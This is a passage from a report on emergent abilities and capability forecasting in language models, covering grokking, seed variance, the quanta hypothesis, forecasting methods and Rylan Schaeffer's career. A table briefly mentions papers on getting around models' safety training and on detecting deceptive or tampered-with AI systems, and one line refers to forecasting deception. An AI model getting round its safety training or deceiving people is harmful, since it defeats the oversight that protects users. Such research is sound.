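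The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced their use of context. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, based on about 15 saved versions of each. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later followed the process in a small labeling task. The network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt. Its loss then dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

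However, the final difference is about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. A plot of this difference against model size would be flat, apart from a step between one-layer and two-layer models. A model can therefore learn an ability abruptly during training without that ability being emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

### Syntax in a masked language model

Grammar learning is a second case in which the loss itself changes suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, from three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's scores rose sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether a model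 assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one.

BLiMP marks each pair right or wrong, so the mirage paper's objection applies to that score. But Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remain under continuous metrics, and they contrast this with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. The transitions also remain when the horizontal axis shows the overall size of the network's weights instead of training steps.

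To date each transition, they looked for the time t at which a curve f bends most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, and the transition is where this expression is largest. The rule picks out a point on any curve, even a gradual one, so it can date a change but not show that the change was abrupt. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the curves.

Chen and colleagues also penalized the model throughout training for attending to grammatical neighbors. It showed neither transition clearly and did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities, so the internal structure seems necessary for them. Someone who knew to watch for that structure would have had only a short warning, because the structure itself appeared suddenly.

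### Grokking and hidden progress

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. The mirage paper's appendix distinguishes grokking from emergence because grokking concerns a single network during training, usually a small one on an artificial task, and the gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones.

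In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

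They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a position on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For two inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. For wrong answers the five waves tend to cancel.

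Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far earlier versions of the network had progressed toward this method. Their *restricted loss* measures performance when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's output. Their *excluded loss* measures performance on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network still depends on memorization.

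| Passes through the training data | Ordinary test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorizes |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | The circular method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off | The memorized solution fades |

Grokking partly supports the metric explanation, because gradual progress underlay the sudden jump in accuracy. But the ordinary test loss jumped too, so replacing accuracy with the usual continuous metric would not have revealed that progress. Restricted loss does reveal it, and is in a sense just another metric, because Nanda and colleagues calculate it from the network's outputs. However, nobody could have chosen it without first working out how the finished network operated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes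 this as typical of such measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a transition would happen.

The parity task in Boaz Barak's reply to the mirage paper shows why a continuous score can miss progress. The task is to tell whether the bits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd or even number. If the positions are 2, 7 and 9, someone who knows only 2 and 7 is right half the time, the same as someone guessing, so even a metric designed to give partial credit gives them none.

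Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, asked whether networks solve parity by finding the right positions by chance. When three of 50 positions are relevant, there are 19,600 possible combinations. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of their million test runs did. They proved that the gradual progress in the weights, which Barak later described in his reply, comes from the training method and not from luck. They call this progress "invisible to loss and error metrics". They also proved that an idealized network's error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all the time before it succeeds. In their experiments, the time to success depended heavily on the random starting weights and much less on the particular examples the network saw.

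### What ten training runs can show

If starting weights matter that much, a curve with one model per size may be misleading. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard investigated this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. For one task, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful runs increased with model size, mostly gradually.

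A made-up example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose researchers train ten models at each of six sizes, and that a successful run scores 85 percent while a failed one scores 5 percent:

| Model size | Successful runs out of ten | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 5% |
| 8 | 6 | 53% | 85% |
| 16 | 8 | 69% | 85% |
| 32 | 9 | 77% | 85% |

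The mean never rises by more than 16 points between neighboring sizes, but the median jumps by 80. Suppose a developer can train only one model per size, and each result is drawn at random from the ten runs at that size. There is about a 50 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, with every smaller model failing and every larger one succeeding. The jump could come between any two neighboring sizes. In nearly all other cases, some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

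Zhao and colleagues illustrated the effect on a counting task, where one seed gave an abrupt curve across model sizes and another gave a nearly straight one. They chose these two seeds as the extremes out of 250. They note that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Neither curve therefore follows one model as it grows.

Their result challenges both sides of the debate. For addition, they scored each run by the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, averaged over the test, and the runs still formed two clusters. That score is continuous, but one bad token can dominate it, so it isn't linear in the per-token error rate, whereas edit distance roughly is. They also found that some runs succeed at much smaller sizes than most do, which counts against the idea that an ability unlocks at a particular large size. Successful runs did appear suddenly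 once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The same mechanism can produce a curve that falls before it rises. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider, even though the successful runs kept improving. The average dipped because runs temporarily became less likely to succeed. Wei had used U-shaped curves as evidence against simple extrapolation, and here the U shape would not appear in a plot of the successful runs alone.

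To test larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam, using 80 seeds. With 10 percent exam questions, the smaller model's runs scored either nearly 0 percent or at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around 25 percent or above. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test indicated that a single cluster was very unlikely.

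This is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem, because a model scores near zero when it fails to give a valid option. The clusters mainly separate models that relearned the exam's format from models that didn't. The runs also shared most of their original weights, so they might vary less than fully independent runs.

Zhao and colleagues avoided both problems in a grammar experiment, though with small models. They trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network should move the main verb's auxiliary and produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that simply moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions were consistent with both rules. On sentences that distinguish the rules, runs with three layers clustered around 70 percent. The six-layer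 networks applied one rule more consistently, so most runs scored 100 percent and some, which had learned the wrong rule, scored 0.

Zhao and colleagues also say that, according to the mirage paper, 8 percent of the BIG-Bench tasks with sharp jumps remain emergent. That misreads the paper's finding that 92 percent of the cases with sharp jumps were scored with multiple choice grade or exact string match. The other 8 percent were scored with other metrics, and the paper does not show that their jumps would still appear under a continuous metric.

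In these experiments, the probability that a training run succeeds changes gradually, which makes it useful for forecasting, but measuring it takes many runs. If 1 percent of small models learn a skill, a developer would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one success. A developer who trains too few models can therefore miss small models' abilities, as can happen when a test is too small, but adding test questions wouldn't help here.

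### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A model can learn particular skills abruptly even when the scaling law is smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea that skills come in discrete units, which it calls *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure, and a model has either learned it or not. The mirage paper discusses this idea as an alternative explanation and calls it "a very interesting hypothesis".

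The hypothesis has three parts: the quanta are discrete, models learn the most useful ones first, and their frequency of use follows a power law. If the k-th most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has learned the first n has an average loss of approximately

L = L∞ + A × n^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that remains after the model has learned all the quanta, and A is a constant. The second term is the total loss from the quanta the model still lacks. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows the usual power law. The derivation gives conditions under which Gwern Branwen's guess, that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many separate gains, would be true.

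Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea in a setting where it should hold. They trained small networks on 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth average loss therefore doesn't show that individual skills improve smoothly.

Real language models fit the hypothesis less neatly. The researchers recorded the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss dropped at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes, which they explained by supposing that several quanta contribute to the same prediction. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain any abrupt curve with one quantum and any gradual curve with many. The researchers called universal discreteness probably their riskiest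 assumption, and granted that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also wrote that some of the sharp drops could be noise, and that several seeds per model size would help to tell. Zhao and colleagues' clusters provide that kind of evidence for a few tasks, but not for the prediction of individual tokens.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta more directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly training on them would change the smallest Pythia model's weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. From Pythia's scaling law, they expected the size of the groups to fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08, and they measured about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak support.

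Later theoretical work keeps the idea of many skills but disputes how models learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from a mathematical model of the data, which supports part of the hypothesis. In that model, however, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model can accurately predict how fast the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for both, which seems closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that this model fully describes scaling.

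If the original hypothesis were right, researchers could use it to forecast abilities that no small model shows. Michaud and colleagues suggest doing this by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. With Pythia's exponent, a skill needed a tenth as often as another would require a model about eight times as large. The calculation assumes that the ability depends on a single quantum and that someone can count how often it helps to predict the training text, which is hard for a skill like deception.

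## What the authors and others found about forecasting abilities, 2024 to 2026

The mirage paper argued that many abilities improve gradually, but it contained no forecasts. In June 2024 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the subject with six co-authors in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They asked why scores on multiple-choice tests are so much harder to predict than a model's loss.

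### From probability to accuracy

They tested five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the computation used to train each model in a family. They tried several kinds of correlation. This report uses the one that compares rankings, where a value of 1 means that every increase in computation improved the score.

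Evaluators get from a model's probabilities to its accuracy in several steps. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation weakened along the way:

| Score for one question | How to calculate it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model might write | About 90% |
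| Raw probability | Undo the logarithm | About 90% |
| Share of the listed options | Divide by the total probability of all the listed options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Add up the squared errors of the shares | About 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Fewer still |

Undoing the logarithm changes nothing here because it leaves the models in the same order. The large drop comes when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose three successively larger models give the correct option probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and give the most likely wrong option 0.005, 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of the correct option doubles each time, but only the first and third models answer correctly.

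In the real data, the probability of the wrong options usually rose with computation too, and it varied by many orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct option. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability of the wrong options as well. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarizing the correlations, the scores fell in the same order at least 82 percent of the time.

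Some of the final drop comes from the measure itself. Even if a family gets a question wrong up to some size and right at every larger size, the correlation for that question, with many models, exceeds 0.75 only if the switch happens in the middle half of the range.

People also rarely need to forecast a single question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel in an average, because accuracy is not linear in the probabilities. Yet if the fluctuations on 1,000 questions were independent, they would mostly cancel under any metric. Shifts that many questions share would remain, such as a misconception that models pick up at one size and lose at another, but the paper does not measure how common those are. The researchers also acknowledge that they used each model family's complete results and held none back to test a forecast.

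### A qualification of the 2023 advice

In the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended continuous or linear metrics for forecasting, such as the Brier score for multiple-choice questions. The 2024 results qualify that advice, because a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score can turn a sudden rise into a gradual one, but on individual questions it tracked computation much less closely than the raw probability did.

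The raw probability of the correct option is easier to predict, but it can rise while the model keeps choosing a wrong option. Wu and Lo found it a poor guide to accuracy on some tests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question and combining the results, but they had only preliminary evidence that this might work.

They also described their earlier result more narrowly, writing that some emergent phenomena can be a mirage. They added that Du and colleagues had found emergence under continuous metrics on many tasks.

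Schaeffer was just as cautious in Imbue's September 2024 podcast episode *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), where he said of emergent abilities that "the jury is definitely still out" and that "maybe you can" get them. In May 2023 he had told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He had clearly retreated from that comment, but hardly from the paper, which was more guarded. He now considered the paper's main lesson to be about prediction. To forecast a model's abilities, he said, people have to think about how the model improves, which metric to use and how much test data there is.

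### Many attempts at the same problem

Two later papers concern tests in which a model writes out an answer and gets many attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, began with an oddity in other researchers' results. If a model makes k attempts at each problem and one success is enough, the average success rate over a whole test follows

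−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants. When success is nearly certain, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so the formula describes failures that decline as a power law. On a single problem, however, a model that succeeds with probability p fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster.

The explanation lies in the mixture of easy and hard problems. Take one problem that a model solves on 10 percent of its attempts, and compare it with a test whose problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1:

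| Attempts | Failure rate on the single problem | Average failure rate on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 999 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

On the test, ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many failures, which is a power law with b = 1. The easy problems soon stop affecting the average, which then depends on the few that the model almost never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the number of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is very small. Using Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems, they confirmed that failures fell exponentially on each problem and that the distribution of success rates had the required tail of very hard problems.

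They then used the explanation for forecasting. Their method estimates the full distribution of success rates, including those too low to measure, and uses it to calculate how the average will improve with more attempts. On artificial data, its error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when there are plenty of samples, so the advantage still needs a practical test.

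This result is about giving one model more attempts, so it does not explain why a larger model succeeds where a smaller one fails. But it strengthens a point that also came up with Hu and colleagues' accelerating curves, that the curve for a whole test can have a shape that no single problem's curve has.

### Forecasts by the mirage paper's own authors

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took up larger models again with Noam Levi of EPFL, a Swiss university. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, combined repeated attempts with training computation C:

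−log(success rate) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E, A and α are constants that depend on the number of attempts. The researchers fitted the formula to Pythia models spanning about five orders of magnitude in computation, which they tested on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Increasing the number of attempts from one to 10,000 lowered E from about 2 to zero and raised α from about 0.12 to about 0.38. Success therefore rose faster with computation, and an apparent ceiling disappeared. An E of 2 means that no amount of computation would raise the success rate above 14 percent. That ceiling is doubtful, because a model from another family scored 26 percent in a later study. It probably reflects Pythia's training or the difficulty of fitting such low scores.

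The researchers then ran the kind of test that the mirage paper had lacked. They fitted the formula to models that used less computation and forecast the result of the 12-billion-parameter model, which used the most. The forecasts became reliable once the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. The error in the negative logarithm of the success rate was then around 10 percent, with either one attempt or 100. If the true success rate were 5 percent, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 3.7 or 6.7 percent.

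The researchers tried two other formulas. One treats the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. It matched the known results more closely but did not forecast the largest model's results much better. The other uses the probability a model gives to the worked solution supplied with each problem. On GSM8K, its constants hardly changed when the researchers fitted it only to models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. This formula's forecasts were no more accurate overall, and it requires the large model's own probabilities, which a developer who has not yet trained that model would have to forecast first.

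These forecasts partly answer the critics who asked in 2023 what the new metrics could predict, and they extrapolate much further than Hu and colleagues' forecasts for a model 1.6 times larger. But Pythia models do poorly on GSM8K when given a single attempt, so forecasting their scores doesn't involve predicting a jump to competence. Success within 10,000 attempts is also weak evidence of ability, because the answers are numbers and a model can guess some of them. Always giving the most common answer in the training problems gets 2.6 percent of GSM8K right, according to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

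### Forecasting while every model still fails

Predicting an ability is harder when all existing models perform at chance. In that 2024 paper, Charlie Snell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, approached this problem through finetuning, which is extra training on the task itself. They found that finetuning lets weaker models, which have a higher loss, perform above chance, and that more finetuning data extends this to even weaker models.

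This gives a forecaster a trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues finetuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted the threshold loss as

threshold = C + k × (log D)^α

where D is the number of finetuning examples and C, k and α are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model with no finetuning. They used only versions of a model with 3 billion parameters for the fit and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion.

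On all four tests, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. The researchers repeated it with weaker and weaker models to see how early they could predict the threshold. For MMLU, they could do so from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (the grammar test) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge).

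Snell and colleagues also predicted, though nobody could check it, that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The existing models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 percent of the problems. The predicted threshold was a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1, which they counted as a success on the other tests, could change the required size severalfold.

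They considered a fourfold lead in training computation far too short for high-stakes decisions. For comparison, they cited OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's programming results, which were based on models trained with a thousandth of the computation. However, those smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

Two years later, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford closed much of that gap on one test. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), they made test problems easier by giving models hints. In one version, the model is given the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it is given the whole solution with random words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences each token the tested model writes. The amount of help, H, can vary continuously, and H = 0 is the original test.

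Hints give small models scores above zero. Without them, models in a family called Delphi scored near zero on GSM8K until training reached 10²² operations. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and help acted much like extra computation, so the researchers fitted one curve to both:

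accuracy = the larger of F and B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is the logarithm of the training computation, or of the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. F is a floor that lets accuracy stay flat until some point and then rise. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they enter its C and set H to zero.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

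Wei said in 2023 that a smooth substitute would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the score people care about. Hints meet that condition better than edit distance or the Brier score has so far, because researchers use them to forecast ordinary accuracy. The result also supports the mirage paper's claim that a flat score can hide real progress.

The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, so it is hard to use for an ability that neither people nor existing models have. The main comparison also leaves out tests on which every model in a family scored zero. The researchers considered these tests trivial to predict, but including them would show whether the method forecasts improvements that never happen.

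*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will appear during a single training run. The method detects an internal structure known to form before the ability does. The researchers fixed their prediction rule before testing it on two new setups with small models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs on one setup and 9 of 10 on the other, with no false alarms.

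They then designed an artificial language in which the early structure is useful on its own. Forecasting from that structure alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the ability could not develop, while a stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave none. A forecaster therefore has to understand how the ability works. The researchers limit their claim to small models and abilities with known precursors.

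### How far the successes generalize

These forecasts rely on curves keeping their shape, and Lourie and colleagues had shown in 2025 how easily the shape can change. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down as models improved, but in another they followed a clean curve. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options. An effect from the number of options would fit the 2024 finding about wrong options, but the comparison does not prove that the options changed the curve.

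Even the choice of text for measuring loss affected the results. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one dataset looked better than those trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues counted 39 percent of tasks as predictable, which is a strict count because it includes only tasks that follow a straight line in a transformed loss. They classed S-shaped curves as irregular, but van Adrichem and colleagues forecast successfully with one. Lourie and colleagues also said their conclusion applied to current practice and that better methods might overcome the problem.

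Lourie and other colleagues found one such improvement in 2026. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. This could make forecasts of loss more reliable and reduce the compute they need, but small errors still grow when researchers extrapolate far. To get from loss to abilities, they assume that models with the same loss and the same training data can do the same things. This assumption helps them compare designs, but they can't use it to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring.

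### What should count as emergence

Some researchers think the dispute over jumps uses the wrong concept. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence, as other sciences use the term, does not have to be abrupt. For example, engineers can predict a fluid's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass, without following each molecule. In their view, the fluid's behavior is emergent because this shorter description works.

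For a language model, they would therefore want evidence that a new and simpler organization inside the network explains its success at a task. They would not treat a sharp rise in a test score as sufficient evidence of emergence, or a gradual rise as evidence against it. By this standard, the circular method of addition that Nanda and colleagues found inside a small network is more relevant than any curve of GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

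Their definition is closer to how physicists use the word, but the question Ganguli and colleagues raised in 2022 still matters. A developer worried about a dangerous ability needs to know when a model will acquire it, however the network is organized internally. An ability could also be emergent by their definition and still be predictable, since a model might acquire a compact internal method gradually.

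### How researchers now cite the mirage paper

Recent papers mostly cite the mirage paper as a partial explanation of emergence. Lourie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that changing the metric can sometimes reduce emergence, but that other cases remain "stubbornly emergent", a phrase they took from Zhao and colleagues. Snell and colleagues reported jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They added that the score relevant to policy may be discontinuous.

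*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, says that many people took Wei and colleagues' account of emergence as evidence against forecasting. It then describes how Hu and colleagues made success rates on individual questions predictable from small models.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still contained both the stronger and the partial reading of the mirage paper, on the same page. In the text, emergent abilities "might be a mirage", while in the caption of the accompanying figure, claimed abilities "evaporate" under a smooth metric.

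## The first author's career before and after the award

Schaeffer was a second-year graduate student when the preprint appeared, according to Stanford HAI. Since winning the award he has contributed to Google's Gemini models and, by his own account, taken a research job at Meta. The prize may have helped him get this work, but so may his strong record before December 2023, the attention the paper had already received, and competition among AI companies for people with his skills. Dates help to separate these influences, because the prize can't have caused anything before the organizers announced it on 11 December 2023.

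### The record before the award

Underline, a site for conference talks, has a short biography of Schaeffer from just before he started his PhD. He was then an incoming Stanford student, interning at Google DeepMind and doing research at MIT. He had already earned a master's degree at Harvard and worked full time as a data scientist at Uber. His internship at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, therefore began more than a year before the prize.

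Schaeffer was also publishing at competitive conferences. The *Publications* page on his personal website lists seven papers from 2020 to 2022, all with him as first author. Four appeared at large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS in 2020 and 2022, UAI in 2021 and ICML in 2022. The four papers were about neuroscience and statistics. In the 2020 paper, he and his colleagues studied how a trained neural network solved a decision task designed for mice. The UAI and ICML papers are about algorithms that find structure in data as the data arrive.

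None of the seven is about language models. He turned to them in 2023, before the award, with the mirage paper, a workshop paper on prompts containing invalid logic, and a satire showing that a model trained on the test questions gets perfect scores.

The list, as it stood in April 2026, also shows how his output changed:

| Year | Papers listed | Schaeffer first author | Someone else first author |
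|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| 2025 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

These counts are rough because they include preprints and workshop papers, and a few projects appear twice in different versions. Even so, the count rose from 3 papers to 11 in 2023, and at least 10 of those 11 were finished before the award.

The number of papers he led hardly changed after the award. The growth in 2024 came entirely from papers that other people led, which rose from 4 to 13. The award could explain this if it made more researchers want to work with him. But doctoral students often join more projects as they become more senior, and part of the increase came from one group of collaborators. John Hughes and Henry Sleight both co-wrote four of the 13 papers. Some of the work must also have begun before the award, including a study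 of leaked test questions that he dates to January 2024, weeks after the ceremony.

### When did he first work at Meta?

The date of the Meta internship matters more than any other in the record. If Meta took him on before he won the prize in December 2023, his first contact with the company, where he later got a job, did not come from the prize.

In an undated biography, STAIR, Koyejo's research group at Stanford, calls Schaeffer a "rising 3rd year" student and lists Meta GenAI, the company's generative AI division, among his previous positions. Stanford HAI described him as a second-year student in May 2023, so the biography would date from that summer, between his second and third years, and the internship would have begun before the award.

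In a later biography, however, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, the same group under its full name, calls him a fourth-year student and adds Google to his past employers. The biography was still on the group's website in August 2026. If he was in his fourth year in 2025–26, he would have been a rising third-year student in the summer of 2024, and the internship could have begun after the prize.

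The conflict disappears if the later biography was out of date. By Stanford HAI's count, he would have been in his fourth year in 2024–25, and the group may not have updated the text after that. The later biography also omits his job at Meta, which suggests it was old. But the earlier biography could also have been out of date, if someone added Meta to the list of employers and forgot to change his year.

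The firmest evidence for the internship's date is that it had ended by 19 September 2024, when Imbue introduced him as someone who had previously interned at Meta on the team that builds Llama. Stanford HAI's article, the only dated statement of his year of study, suggests 2023, but one journalist's description is weak evidence. Even an internship in early 2024 would not show that the prize led to it, because companies often arrange internships months ahead.

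### The record after the award

Much of what Schaeffer did after December 2023 grew out of connections or interests that he already had:

| Later work | Date | What came before the award |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on getting around models' safety training | 2024 | Two workshop papers on detecting deceptive or tampered-with AI systems, July 2023 |
| Two *Nature* papers on activity across the mouse brain | 2025 | A NeurIPS 2020 paper with the same collaboration, the International Brain Laboratory |
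| Contribution to the Gemini 2.5 report | 2025 | Internship at Google DeepMind |
| Oral presentation at ICML on repeated attempts | July 2025 | The mirage paper's work on metrics and scaling |
| ICLR paper on forecasting from smaller models | January 2026 | The same work, with the same two co-authors |
| Research job at Meta | By June 2026 | Possibly the Meta internship |

Given the earlier connections in the table, it is hard to argue that the prize gave him access to organizations that had been closed to him. It could still have had some effect. Google, for example, might have invited its former intern back partly because he had since won an award.

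Publication dates can also mislead, because papers appear long after the work starts. In the September 2024 interview, Schaeffer said that tasks in which a model must override its usual behavior, for example by giving a well-known phrase an unusual ending, were highly predictive of which language models people prefer. His list dates a paper on predicting human evaluations to February 2025, more than a year after the prize, but he had results from that project to discuss within nine months of the prize.

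Schaeffer's list understates some of his success. It marks the 2024 paper on forecasting multiple-choice scores as under review, but according to Miranda's CV, the paper won an outstanding paper award at an ICML workshop in July 2024 and appeared at the main conference in 2025. The study of leaked test questions won a best paper award at another workshop in 2024. Schaeffer was one of several authors on both papers, and each award committee was judging new work. The NeurIPS prize may have made reviewers look at his papers more favorably, but nobody can tell that from a list of acceptances.

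### The job at Meta

In a June 2026 copy of his X profile, Schaeffer describes himself as a research scientist at Meta's TBD lab, on leave from Stanford. His research group's biography of him did not mention the job two months later.

TBD is short for "to be determined" (Huang, *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*). By August 2025 Meta had split its AI organization into four groups. One of them, TBD Lab, worked on large language models under Alexandr Wang (The Next Web, 2026). Schaeffer therefore probably joined between August 2025 and June 2026, roughly two years or more after the award.

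Meta was hiring aggressively in that period. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) counted more than a dozen former OpenAI employees who had joined its AI unit in two months. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, a co-author of the original ChatGPT paper, became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group. Meta also lost Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, who left in November 2025 and then started a company with a founding team drawn almost entirely from Meta's researchers.

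Strong demand means that someone with experience on both Llama and Gemini would have had good prospects without a prize. That experience is also closer to the work of a laboratory that builds language models than a critique of how other people score them is. But demand does not explain why Meta chose Schaeffer over other candidates.

### The paper, the publicity and the prize

An award-winning paper can help its author in at least two ways. People may admire the work, or they may pay attention to it because it won an award. Only the second effect is due to the award, and the mirage paper had already received a good deal of attention before any committee considered it.

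The dated press coverage on Miranda's CV gives a rough measure of attention before and after the prize. Five items about the paper date from May 2023, including articles in The Register, Forbes and Vice. He also lists a New York Times article from June 2023 about a technological "singularity". After the prize, he lists Quanta's article, Andrew Ng's letter, a piece in American Scientist, the AIhub interview and a citation in the White House's *Economic Report of the President*, all from between February and April 2024.

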